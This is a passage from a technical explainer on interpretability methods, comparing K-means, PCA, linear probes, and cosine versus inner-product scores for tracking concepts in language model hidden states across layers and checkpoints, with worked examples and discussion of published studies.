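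Even the logistic probe's 71.0% accuracy overstates how well it did. Another method in the same comparison scored 67.3% while detecting almost no hallucinations, so a detector can be right about two-thirds of the time by nearly always answering "no". The F1 score, which combines the share of hallucinations caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.24 for the logistic probe and 0.63 for LAT. A probe fitted by linear regression instead reached 0.62, so not all supervised methods fail this way. The logistic probe probably relied on features specific to the question-answering data, which raised its score there but helped little elsewhere.

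## K-means clustering compared with PCA

K-means, like PCA, can produce a concept direction without labels. It divides the vectors into groups, and the direction is the difference between two group averages. K-means and PCA often produce nearly the same direction, and studies sometimes present them as alternatives. But the shape of the data affects them differently, and both can miss a concept that a linear probe detects perfectly.

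### The algorithm with two groups

Given vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$, K-means with $K = 2$ looks for the two groups $C_1$ and $C_2$ that minimise the squared error

$$J = \sum_{i\in C_1}\lVert x_i - m_1\rVert^2 + \sum_{i\in C_2}\lVert x_i - m_2\rVert^2,$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the group averages, called centroids. No computer could try every division, since there are more than $10^{76}$ ways to divide 256 vectors into two groups. The usual algorithm starts with a guess and improves it:

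1. Choose two of the vectors at random as the starting centroids.
2. Assign every vector to the nearer centroid.
3. Replace each centroid with the average of the vectors assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no vector changes group.

K-means can split the numbers 1, 2, 3, 9, 10 and 11 into two groups, with 1 and 2 as the starting centroids. Only the number 1 is nearer to the first centroid, so the groups are {1} and {2, 3, 9, 10, 11}, with averages 1 and 7. The numbers 2 and 3 are nearer to 1 than to 7, so they move to the first group. The averages become 2 and 10, and no number moves again. The squared error falls from 70 for the first grouping to 4 for the final one.

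Neither the assignment step nor the averaging step can increase the squared error $J$, so k-means always stops, but sometimes at a clustering that doesn't minimize $J$. Researchers therefore run it from several random starts and keep the result with the lowest $J$.

The direction is $v = m_1 - m_2$. A vector $x$ is nearer to $m_1$ exactly when $v \cdot x$ exceeds $\tfrac12(\lVert m_1\rVert^2 - \lVert m_2\rVert^2)$, so the boundary between the groups is a hyperplane, as it is for a linear probe. The numbering of the groups is arbitrary, like the sign of a principal component, so a researcher needs some labelled examples to decide which group represents the presence of the concept.

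K-means can be applied to hidden states or to differences within contrast pairs. If all the differences run from the negative text to the positive one, K-means discards the shift they share, because adding the same vector to every point moves both centroids equally and leaves $v$ unchanged. A researcher using PCA can keep the shift by skipping the centring, but K-means has no such option, so the researcher has to reverse about half of the pairs so that the differences form two groups on opposite sides of zero.

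### Why the two methods often agree

Suppose the vectors are centred, with $n_1$ of them in the first group and $n_2$ in the second. The squared error is then

$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i\rVert^2 - \frac{n_1 n_2}{n}\lVert m_1 - m_2\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the same for every division, so minimising $J$ means making the second term as large as possible. To connect this with PCA, give each vector a number $q_i$ that records its group: $\sqrt{n_2/(n n_1)}$ in the first group and $-\sqrt{n_1/(n n_2)}$ in the second. These numbers sum to zero and their squares sum to 1. Substituting them gives

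$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i x_i = \sqrt{\frac{n_1 n_2}{n}}\,(m_1 - m_2), \qquad J = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i\rVert^2 - \Big\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i x_i\Big\rVert^2.$$

K-means therefore maximises $\lVert\sum q_i x_i\rVert^2$, where each $q_i$ can take only one of two values. This restriction makes the problem hard. If the $q_i$ can instead be any numbers that sum to zero and whose squares sum to 1, the best $q_i$ is proportional to the projection of $x_i$ on the first principal component. Ding and He proved this in *K-means Clustering via Principal Component Analysis* (2004), and showed that for more than two groups, further principal components give the solution in the same way.

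The sum $\sum q_i x_i$ points along the first principal component when $q$ is relaxed, and from one centroid to the other when $q$ is two-valued. If the projections on the first component already form two tight clumps, rounding them to two values changes little, so the two directions are close. Ding and He also bounded the error from below by showing that no division into two groups can reduce the average squared error per vector by more than the variance along the first principal component.

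### A topic that outweighs the concept

Suppose hidden states have two coordinates. The first is $+3$ for texts about sport and $-3$ for texts about cooking, and the second is $+1$ when the concept is present and $-1$ when it is absent. The four combinations are equally common, with a small scatter around each.

The variance is about 9 along the topic axis and 1 along the concept axis, so the first principal component lies along the topic axis. Dividing the texts by topic lowers the average squared error from 10 to 1, while dividing them by concept lowers it only to 9, so the best K-means division is also by topic. Both methods classify the concept at chance, 50%. A linear probe trained on labels classifies it without error using the second coordinate.

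K-means can find the concept here by chance. In about a quarter of random starts, the two initial centroids are texts that share a topic but differ in the concept. The algorithm then divides the texts by concept, puts the centroids at about $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, and stops, because every text is already in the group with the nearer centroid. Running it from more starts makes it less likely that the researcher keeps this division, because other starts find the division by topic, which has a lower squared error.

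Well-matched contrast pairs solve this problem. If both texts in a pair are about the same topic, the topic cancels in the difference, leaving $(0, 2)$, or $(0, -2)$ for reversed pairs. Both methods then return the concept axis.

### A broad cloud and two tight groups

PCA and K-means can also disagree when data is unlimited. Suppose the first coordinate of the hidden states follows a Gaussian distribution with variance 3, as some gradual property of the texts might. The second coordinate is $+1.5$ with the concept and $-1.5$ without it, which gives it a variance of 2.25. The hidden states then form two long parallel strips.

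PCA returns the gradual property because its variance, 3, is larger than the concept's, 2.25. K-means looks for the division that most reduces the squared error. Dividing the texts by concept removes all the variance along the second axis, a reduction of 2.25. If we instead cut the Gaussian cloud through its centre, the average of each half lies $\sqrt{3}\times\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 1.38$ from the centre, so the reduction is $1.38^2$, or about 1.91. The best K-means division is therefore by concept.

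Splitting Gaussian data in two removes $2/\pi$ of the variance along the axis of the split, about 64%, whereas separating two tight groups removes all of it. A concept with two distinct states can therefore determine the K-means division even if it has somewhat less variance than a gradual property. This doesn't help a researcher who is interested in the gradual property. For example, if the first axis represented the intensity of anger and the second represented whether a text was a question, the first principal component would track anger, while K-means would separate questions from other texts.

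The centroids alone do not show whether the data contained two groups. K-means would put them 3 apart for the two real groups and 2.76 apart for the single cloud. A researcher can check by plotting the projections on $v$ and looking for a gap.

This example also shows that squared error indicates little about the concept. *Approximating K-means-type clustering via semidefinite programming* gives a fast procedure for turning a PCA-based solution into a two-group division whose squared error is at most twice the minimum. Here, cutting the cloud leaves a squared error of 3.34, only 11% above the minimum of 3.00, but the resulting groups are unrelated to the concept.

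### Distracting features in language models

The topic example closely resembles experiments on real models. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find out, without labels, which answers a language model represents as true. They gave the model each question twice, each time with one of two opposite answers, and searched for a direction that separated the true answers from the false ones. Their main method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe to give the two answers confident probabilities that sum to 1.

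Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, tested whether such methods find the intended feature when the texts contain a more prominent one. In their main experiments, they used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, and film reviews from IMDb. Each review appeared twice, once followed by "positive" and once by "negative". They subtracted the average hidden state of the texts ending in "positive" from the hidden state of each of those texts, did the same for "negative", and rescaled the results. They then applied PCA and two-cluster K-means to the difference between the two hidden states in each pair.

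With the ordinary prompt, both methods classified the reviews well. Farquhar and colleagues then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the others. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, while both methods distinguished banana from shed with high accuracy. When the prompt contained a fictional character Alice's opinion of the review, chosen at random, both methods grouped the prompts by her opinion instead of the review's. PCA and K-means performed alike in all the experiments, as we would expect from Ding and He's result if the projections formed two clumps.

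Surprisingly, the added word had an effect even though both texts in a pair end in it and it ought to cancel. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. Write $\ell = \pm 1$ for the answer in the prompt, $r = \pm 1$ for the review's true sentiment and $w = \pm 1$ for the added word. Suppose the model has one coordinate for $w$ and another for the product $\ell w$. When we subtract the coordinates of the $\ell = -1$ text from those of the $\ell = +1$ text, the $w$ coordinate cancels, but the $\ell w$ coordinate becomes $2w$. Subtracting the averages doesn't remove it, because $w$ is $+1$ in half the pairs and $-1$ in the other half.

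The feature the researchers want has the same form. An answer fits the review when $\ell r = +1$, and this coordinate becomes $2r$ in the difference. The differences therefore form four groups, one for each combination of word and sentiment, as in the topic example. If the model represents $\ell w$ more strongly than $\ell r$, both methods return the word. This explanation accounts for the main result, but the experiments do not establish that Chinchilla has such coordinates.

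A combination of this kind is easier to imagine for Alice's opinion, because a model may well represent whether the answer repeats a word from earlier in the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the feature they found may represent only this repetition rather than what Alice believes.

PCA and K-means still did well on DBpedia, a set of texts classified by subject, where the correct answer was more prominent in Chinchilla's activations than "banana" or "shed". The distractions had less effect on a version of T5 fine-tuned to follow instructions, and Farquhar and colleagues repeated Alice's opinion several times to get a clear effect. In another experiment, the prompt only implied Alice's opinion, by explaining that she always gives the wrong answer when a text is about a company. CCS matched her opinion in almost half of its runs, but PCA and K-means mostly gave the correct subject.

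On DBpedia with the original T5-11B, the methods without labels scored about 50%, while logistic regression, which uses labels, solved the task. Farquhar and colleagues take this to mean that the information was linearly encoded but not prominent enough for the other methods to find. However, they report the accuracy of logistic regression on its own training examples, which it may have fitted by chance if there were few examples relative to the number of dimensions. Laurito and colleagues provide better evidence by repeating the random-word experiment on Mistral-7B with 30% of the examples held out. Logistic regression scored 94% and PCA 51%.

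### Better pairs and better normalisation

Contrast pairs may still be valuable despite these results, even if the search for consistent probabilities is not. Farquhar and colleagues cite an analysis by Scott Emmons that found PCA on the pair differences to be about 97% to 98% as effective as CCS, so most of the success comes from the pairs. But taking the difference removes only what the two texts share and the model represents separately from the answer, so it does not remove combinations such as $\ell w$.

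Laurito and colleagues try to remove these combinations by normalising the data in groups. They average the two hidden states in each pair, which cancels everything that depends on the answer, and cluster these averages with HDBSCAN, which determines the number of clusters automatically. If the clusters correspond to the added words, $w$ is constant within each one, so subtracting the averages of the "positive" and "negative" texts separately within each cluster also removes $\ell w$. The table gives the accuracies on the film reviews for Mistral-7B.

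| Method | Random words, usual normalisation | Random words, by cluster | Alice's opinion, usual normalisation | Alice's opinion, by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 51% | 81% | 68% | 69% |
| CCS | 53% | 77% | 56% | 77% |
| Logistic regression | 94% | – | 85% | – |

Normalising by cluster raised PCA's accuracy by 30 points with random words but by only one point with Alice's opinion. Laurito and colleagues also found Alice's opinion less distracting than Farquhar and colleagues had, so its effect seems to depend on the model. They did not test K-means on the normalised differences.

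The method depends on the average of each pair containing no information about the concept. Laurito and colleagues say that this seems to hold in practice but needs more investigation. The assumption is risky for a series of checkpoints, because a model that has learned to recognise a favourable review may represent that fact in both texts of the pair, making $r$ part of their average. If this became prominent during training, the clusters could begin to follow the sentiment. Normalisation would then remove $\ell r$ along with the distraction, and accuracy would fall just as the concept became stronger.

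Most studies of concept formation can use a simpler remedy, which is to label the examples and take the difference between the mean activations of the positive and negative ones. Burns and colleagues avoided labels because they wanted a method for questions to which people may not know the answer, but researchers who write their own contrast pairs already have the labels. If "Banana" and "Shed" are each as common in the positive examples as in the negative ones, their effect averages out of the mean difference.

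### A mean difference under the name of K-means

Some work on checkpoints uses the labels but calls the method K-means. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) tracks directions for six emotions through a model's training. Like the published version, *Linear Steerability in Language Models* (2025), it presents K-means with $K = 2$ as an alternative to PCA, and it refers to Appendix L for details. The formula in that appendix subtracts the average hidden state of all the negative training examples from that of all the positive ones, and the researchers fixed these two sets when they wrote the texts. The method doesn't choose starting centroids, assign examples to the nearer one or repeat these steps. It computes the mean difference, which equals a K-means direction only if the clusters match the labels exactly.

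If the code followed the formula, the resulting direction is not evidence that the hidden states fall into two groups by emotion, because any two labelled sets have a mean difference, even when the labels are assigned by coin toss. Unlike PCA, this method also uses labels, which alone could explain an earlier onset under "K-means".

### When a method fails at an early checkpoint

The cloud example extends to a series of checkpoints in which the gradual property keeps its variance of 3 while the two concept groups move apart, from $\pm 1.0$ to $\pm 1.8$. The table assumes unlimited data and the best K-means division at each checkpoint.

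| Position of the groups | Variance due to the concept | Linear probe | K-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1.0 | 1.00 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| ±1.2 | 1.44 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| ±1.4 | 1.96 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| ±1.6 | 2.56 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| ±1.8 | 3.24 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A researcher using K-means would date the concept to the third checkpoint, and one using PCA to the fifth, although the probe detects it perfectly from the first. PCA failed at the first four checkpoints because another property varied more than the concept, and K-means failed at the first two because another division reduced the squared error more. Neither method's failure shows that the concept was absent or that a linear rule could not detect it.

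With labels, a researcher can find out why K-means failed. If dividing the examples by label gives a lower squared error than K-means did, the algorithm stopped before finding the best division and needs more starts. If it gives a higher error, K-means found a division that fits the vectors more closely, and the researcher can check whether that division matches topic, length or some other known property. It may match none, because 256 vectors in thousands of dimensions can be divided in so many ways that one division will fit the noise better than the true division fits a weak concept. PCA can likewise return a chance pattern when a concept is below its detection threshold.

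PCA's result is especially uncertain when no component dominates. She and colleagues report that early in training the first component accounted for about as much variance as each of the next few, and that its share grew later. When the shares are nearly equal, a slightly different set of texts can produce a quite different first component, so PCA's failure at that stage is very weak evidence about the concept.

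PCA's score also depends on the prompt, as Zou and colleagues found with their template. When Laurito and colleagues asked Mistral-7B whether various claims were true, PCA scored 66%. After they added an instruction to interpret each claim literally and beware of common myths, PCA scored 79%. Logistic regression scored 81% with both prompts, so a 13-point rise in a PCA curve need not mean that a labelled probe would score any higher.

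A probe's failure on held-out examples is stronger evidence than a failure of PCA or k-means that a concept isn't linearly represented, because a probe doesn't need the concept to be the largest source of variation. But a probe can also fail because it has too few training examples. If it fails with 256 texts, the researcher should repeat the test with several thousand before concluding that no linear rule can detect the concept at that checkpoint.

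## Scoring hidden states by inner product or cosine similarity

Researchers can score any text by comparing its hidden state with a concept direction, usually by inner product or cosine similarity. The two scores differ only in that the inner product depends on the vectors' lengths. Because the length of hidden states varies between layers and can change during training, researchers can reach opposite conclusions about how a concept develops depending on which score they use.

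### What each score keeps

For a hidden state $h$ and a concept direction $v$ with angle $\theta$ between them,

$$h\cdot v = \lVert h\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert\cos\theta, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Unlike cosine similarity, the inner product of a hidden state $h$ and a direction $v$ depends on the lengths of both vectors. If $v$ has length 1, the inner product measures how far $h$ extends along $v$.

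Researchers should scale $v$ to length 1 before comparing checkpoints, because the raw mean difference grows with the length of the hidden states. If every hidden state doubled in length without changing direction, the mean difference would also double, so its inner product with each hidden state would quadruple. With $v$ scaled to length 1, the inner product would only double. The cosine similarity would stay the same in either case.

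Suppose the hidden state of a text about betrayal has length 10 at one checkpoint and a cosine of 0.3 with a unit concept direction, so its projection score is 3. At a later checkpoint the length is 40 and the cosine is 0.1, so the score is 4. The projection score rose by a third and the cosine fell by two-thirds because the part of the hidden state along the concept direction grew from 3 to 4, while the part at right angles to it grew from 9.5 to 39.8.

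One reason to prefer the cosine here is that each layer in most language models normalises the hidden state to a standard size before using it. The concept therefore makes up a smaller share of what the next layer receives at the second checkpoint. But the network can compensate by learning larger weights for the concept's direction, so a lower cosine doesn't necessarily mean that later layers use the concept less.

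### How much the length of hidden states changes

In GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model, the average hidden state gets about 4.5% longer per layer between layers 5 and 41, or roughly fivefold overall. A chart of projection scores by layer would therefore make the concept appear to strengthen with depth even if the cosine never changed. In some of EleutherAI's models, however, the length falls at some layers. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) found in *Transformer Dynamics* that hidden states also change faster from one layer to the next as depth increases.

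The evidence about training is less direct. *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) measured the length of the vector of all the weights in T5-base, a Google model with 220 million parameters, at 104 checkpoints. The length grew in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps. The growth was faster in later layers.

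Normalisation between layers removes part of the effect of larger weights on the length of hidden states. To test how scale affects direction, Merrill and colleagues multiplied all the weights of several trained models by 1,000. In the final layers of T5 and XLNet, the new hidden states had a cosine of at least 0.9 with the old ones. With randomly initialised weights, the cosine was close to zero for every model except T5. This suggests that uniform weight growth late in training changes the direction of hidden states little, although a weakness of the cosine in XLNet makes this result less certain.

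Researchers already have the hidden states, so they can plot the average length of those states at each checkpoint beside the projection score, without assuming how length grows during training. If the length quadruples while the score rises by a third, growth in length alone could account for the rise.

### When length carries information

Cosine similarity stays the same when the whole hidden state is scaled up or down. If anger lies along the first coordinate, and a mildly annoyed text has the hidden state $(3,4)$ and a furious one has $(6,8)$, their projection scores are 3 and 6, but both cosines are 0.6. The cosine would increase if only the first coordinate grew.

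Length has a precise meaning at the model's output. To predict the next word, a language model multiplies the final hidden state $\lambda$, after the last normalisation, by a vector $\gamma(y)$ for each word $y$ in its vocabulary. These are the unembedding vectors. The probability of a word is proportional to $\exp(\lambda\cdot\gamma(y))$, so

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = \lambda\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big).$$

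If $\lambda$ doubles in length, the model's odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1, but the cosine stays the same.

The cosine can also depend on how common a word is. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) compared cosines from BERT with human judgements. The cosine underestimated how similar frequent words are, even after controlling for words with several meanings. If the texts with a concept contain rarer words than the texts without it (e.g. "betrayed" versus "greeted"), some of the difference in cosine may reflect word frequency.

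### A large shared mean

The hidden states in a layer often point in similar directions regardless of the input text, a property called anisotropy. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine similarity between the hidden states of randomly chosen words in GPT-2, a 12-layer model. It was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and nearly 1 in the last layer.

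A large shared mean can produce it. Write each hidden state as $h_i = m + x_i$, where $m$ is the mean over all texts and $x_i$ is what distinguishes text $i$. If the $x_i$ have equal lengths and are at right angles to $m$ and to each other, the cosine between any two hidden states is

$$\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\lVert m\rVert^2+\lVert x\rVert^2}.$$

An average cosine of 0.6 then means that the shared mean accounts for 60% of the squared length. At 0.99, the differences between texts account for 1% of it.

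The mean hidden state affects concept scores. Suppose the concept direction is $(1,0)$ and the mean is $(6,8)$, with texts that contain the concept at $(7,8)$ and texts without it at $(5,8)$. Their cosines with the concept direction are 0.66 and 0.53, so a text without the concept still appears closely aligned with it. If the mean moves to $(-6,8)$ at the next checkpoint, the cosines become $-0.53$ and $-0.66$. A researcher who plotted only the texts with the concept would see their scores collapse, with the cosine falling from 0.66 to $-0.53$ and the projection from 7 to $-5$, although the two groups are as far apart as before.

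Centring the hidden states by subtracting their mean removes this problem for both scores, because it leaves the two groups at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ at both checkpoints. Centring the differences within contrast pairs before PCA can remove the concept. Here we subtract the same vector from texts with and without the concept, so the difference between them does not change.

Centring matters even more when a study compares the cosines of two groups. If the mean in the example changed from $(6,8)$ to $(6,80)$, the gap between the groups' cosines would shrink from 0.13 to 0.02. The gap between their projection scores would still be 2, because the mean cancels in the subtraction.

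The texts used to calculate the mean should be the same at every checkpoint, with equal numbers with and without the concept. If 90% of them have the concept, the mean lies close to that group. After centring, texts with the concept score a tenth of the distance between the groups, and texts without it score minus nine-tenths of that distance.

Ethayarajh used a different correction, subtracting the average cosine between random words from each result. This removes the baseline but leaves the scale compressed. If random words have an average cosine of 0.99, no adjusted score can exceed 0.01, while in layers where the average is 0.6, scores can reach 0.4. The correction therefore partly explains the low adjusted similarity between uses of the same word in GPT-2's last layer, which Ethayarajh took as evidence that the layer is almost maximally sensitive to context.

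### A few outsized dimensions

Anisotropy need not involve the whole space. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine into the contribution of each coordinate:

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{u_jv_j}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

One study calculated how much each dimension contributed to the average cosine similarity between words, using 500,000 pairs of words from Wikipedia and four models with 768 dimensions. In two layers of XLNet, a single dimension contributed over 99% of the average.

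They also removed the largest contributors and recalculated every cosine. The table shows the share of variance in the original cosines that the new ones explain. The comparison is word2vec, an older method that gives each word one vector regardless of context.

| Model and layer | One dimension removed | Three dimensions removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 5% | 5% |
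| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 3% | 2% |
| Word2vec | 99.8% | 99.3% |

In BERT's layer 11, one dimension out of 768 largely determined which words appeared similar. The dominant dimensions often responded to full stops or to the first position in the text. When Timkey and van Schijndel set them to zero in GPT-2 and XLNet, the models' predictions barely changed, so a dimension's effect on cosine similarity doesn't reliably indicate its effect on the model's predictions.

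An outsized dimension can lower a concept's cosine even if the concept direction doesn't include it, because it lengthens the hidden state. In XLNet's final layer, one dimension had an average value of 180, while the other 767 had a standard deviation of 0.77 and together have a length of about 21. If a hidden state extends 5 units along the concept direction, its cosine is 0.23 without the large dimension and 0.03 with it. If such a dimension emerged during training, the cosine of every concept would fall at once.

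The same dimension weakens Merrill and colleagues' evidence about direction. Two XLNet hidden states could have a cosine similarity above 0.9 just because both have this large coordinate, even if they differ in every other coordinate.

Projection scores avoid the problem of total length, but an outsized dimension can still affect them through the concept direction. If texts with the concept end in a full stop more often than texts without it, the mean difference will have a large component along a dimension that responds to full stops. Matching the punctuation within contrast pairs prevents this.

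### Standardising the coordinates

Timkey and van Schijndel's preferred remedy was to subtract the mean of each coordinate and divide by its standard deviation:

$$z_j = \frac{h_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}.$$

On 4,577 word pairs that people had rated for similarity, standardising the hidden states brought their cosines closer to the human ratings in every layer of every model tested, except the early layers of BERT. Centring alone also helped in most cases, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outsized dimensions have high variance as well as a large mean.

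Another remedy is to centre the hidden states and remove their first few principal components. This is risky for studies of concept formation, because if a concept becomes one of the largest sources of variation during training, this step would remove it from the scores.

Standardising has a milder form of the same defect, because $\sigma_j$ includes the variation that the concept produces. Suppose a coordinate is $+a$ with the concept and $-a$ without it, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Its total standard deviation is $\sqrt{a^2+1}$, so after standardising, texts with the concept average $a/\sqrt{a^2+1}$. As $a$ grows from 1 to 3 to 10, this average rises from 0.71 to 0.95 to 0.995, so the concept would seem to level off early even though $a$ kept growing.

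The concept direction must also match the new coordinates. Standardising divides each coordinate of a mean difference by $\sigma_j$, but a probe's weights must be multiplied by $\sigma_j$ to give the same scores as before. It's easier to estimate the direction from the standardised hidden states than to convert an existing one.

A researcher can tell whether these corrections matter by calculating the average cosine between random texts at each checkpoint. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) also proposes a simple check of whether cosine is reliable for a given text encoder.

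### Whether the scale of the coordinates is arbitrary

A more basic objection is that training may not determine the cosine at all. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied recommendation models, which predict a user's interest in an item from the inner product of a user vector and an item vector. Multiplying a coordinate by 3 in every item vector and dividing it by 3 in every user vector leaves all predictions unchanged but changes the cosines between items. For example, the item vectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ have a cosine of 0. Tripling the first coordinate gives $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, which have a cosine of 0.8, while tripling the second instead gives a cosine of $-0.8$.

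Steck and colleagues proved that one common training objective has this freedom. In an extreme case, an allowed rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero. Another objective, which penalises the size of the user and item vectors separately, determines the cosines uniquely, though not necessarily in a way that reflects meaning. They proved these results only for linear models, but expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems.

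*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the training objective is at fault. If training forces every item vector to have length 1, a rescaling would usually break that constraint. Normalising the vectors after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary scale has already affected their directions. The argument is right for most collections of vectors, but the proof overlooks exceptions. For example, multiplying the first coordinates of the unit vectors $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71,-0.71)$ by $\sqrt{1.5}$ and their second coordinates by $\sqrt{0.5}$ keeps both lengths at 1 but changes their cosine from 0 to 0.5. The reply also helps little with language models, since the usual next-token objective doesn't train their hidden states to be compared by cosine.

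*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) extends the objection to hidden states. If a linear layer with weights $W$ follows the hidden state $h$, replacing $h$ with $Dh$ and $W$ with $WD^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix $D$. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, such a change left every prediction the same but altered the cosines between hidden states by 0.13 on average. It also changed about 16% of each hidden state's ten nearest neighbours. Cain reports about 28%, but this misreads the overlap of 0.72, which is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct neighbours in the two lists combined.

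A language model allows less of this freedom. Normalisation divides each hidden state by its overall size, and rescaling coordinates by different factors changes that size by different amounts for different texts, so the later weights can't fully compensate. Rotations change neither the size nor the cosines. The exact form of the objection therefore applies mainly to the final hidden state, after the last normalisation. A weaker form applies at every layer, because training doesn't guarantee that a coordinate's scale reflects its importance, as the outsized dimensions show.

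Cain recommends using either quantities that don't depend on the coordinates or coordinates fixed by an explicit rule. The held-out accuracy of a linear probe without a penalty on its weights doesn't depend on the coordinates, since the probe can adjust to any invertible $D$. One explicit rule is whitening, which transforms the hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction. Unlike standardising, whitening also corrects for large variation spread across many coordinates. But the centred hidden states of 256 texts vary in at most 255 directions, so estimating the transformation in 4,096 dimensions requires many more texts, which can be unlabelled.

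*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. For example, a claim that two concepts are at right angles makes sense only after we decide which changes of coordinates to ignore.

### An inner product from the output vocabulary

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that replacing each $\gamma(y)$ by $A\gamma(y)$ and $\lambda$ by $A^{-\top}\lambda$ leaves all the model's output probabilities unchanged, so training doesn't select one inner product. They choose one, which they call the causal inner product, that puts two concepts at right angles if they can vary independently, such as whether a word is English or French and whether it refers to a man or a woman.

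To calculate it, they assume that the value of one such concept in a randomly chosen vocabulary word reveals nothing about the other. Under this and some further assumptions, one solution for two differences between unembedding vectors, $\bar\gamma$ and $\bar\gamma'$, is

$$\langle\bar\gamma,\bar\gamma'\rangle_C = \bar\gamma^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\bar\gamma',$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary.

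This formula applies to the output words. Final hidden states transform in the opposite way, so their inner product uses the covariance itself instead of its inverse:

$$\langle\lambda,\lambda'\rangle_C = \lambda^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\,\lambda'.$$

The model gives each word $y$ the score $\lambda\cdot\gamma(y)$ before converting scores to probabilities, so in the second formula $\lambda^\top\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\lambda'$ is the covariance between the word scores from the two hidden states. The corresponding cosine is their correlation across the vocabulary. Two hidden states are similar by this measure if they give relatively high scores to the same words, whatever coordinates the model uses. Steck and colleagues similarly suggest comparing a recommendation model's predictions instead of its learned vectors.

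Park and colleagues tested the idea on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B. Most pairs of concept directions were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, except among related concepts. The direction from French to Spanish words also distinguished Wikipedia passages in the two languages. For the prompt "Long live the", adding a vector derived from the male–female direction made "queen" the most likely next word.

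The near-right angles are weak evidence that the inner product captures meaning. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this work and of Park and colleagues' follow-up, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, finds the same pattern where it shouldn't appear. After whitening, words for joy were nearly at right angles to sadness, although we might expect them to point in opposite directions. Invented categories that grouped words such as "toaster" and "penguin" were also nearly at right angles, as were concept vectors from an untrained unembedding matrix. The critique attributes this partly to whitening and partly to the number of dimensions. The cosine between random vectors in $d$ dimensions is typically about $1/\sqrt d$, which is only 0.016 for $d=4{,}096$.

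Some of the structure that Park and colleagues found among related concepts could also arise by default. Suppose the French, German and Spanish versions of a word have unrelated vectors of equal length. The differences from French to German and from French to Spanish still have a cosine similarity of 0.5, because both subtract the same French vector.

Researchers still build on the causal inner product, as in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), but Park and colleagues acknowledge two limits that matter for tracking concepts. Their conditions leave one free number per dimension, which they set to 1 without a principled reason, and their work doesn't cover intermediate layers, where most probes are used. The covariance of the unembedding vectors also changes during training, so a change in the causal cosine between checkpoints may come from those vectors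 as well as the hidden states.

### The gap between the groups relative to their spread

To find out whether a concept has become easier to read, a researcher needs to know how far apart the two groups are compared with the variation inside each. Project the held-out hidden states onto the concept direction $v$, and let $m_+$ and $m_-$ be the average scores with and without the concept and $s_+$ and $s_-$ the standard deviations. The standardised gap is

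$$G=\frac{m_+-m_-}{\sqrt{(s_+^2+s_-^2)/2}}.$$

Multiplying every hidden state by the same number scales the numerator and denominator equally, and adding the same vector to every hidden state changes neither, so the standardised gap $G$ doesn't depend on overall scale or a shared mean. Its denominator excludes the difference between the groups, so $G$ doesn't level off as the concept grows, unlike scores that divide by the total standard deviation. If both groups are Gaussian with equal spread, a threshold halfway between their means correctly classifies a fraction $\Phi(G/2)$ of the hidden states, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

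In the betrayal example, the projection score rose from 3 to 4 and the cosine fell from 0.3 to 0.1. These changes can accompany either an improvement or a decline. We take 3 and 4 as the average scores of texts with the concept. The table adds two possible sets of values for the texts without it and for the spread at the later checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | With concept | Without concept | Spread | Gap $G$ | Accuracy |
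|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 69% |
| Later, case A | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4.0 | 98% |
| Later, case B | 4 | 3.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 55% |

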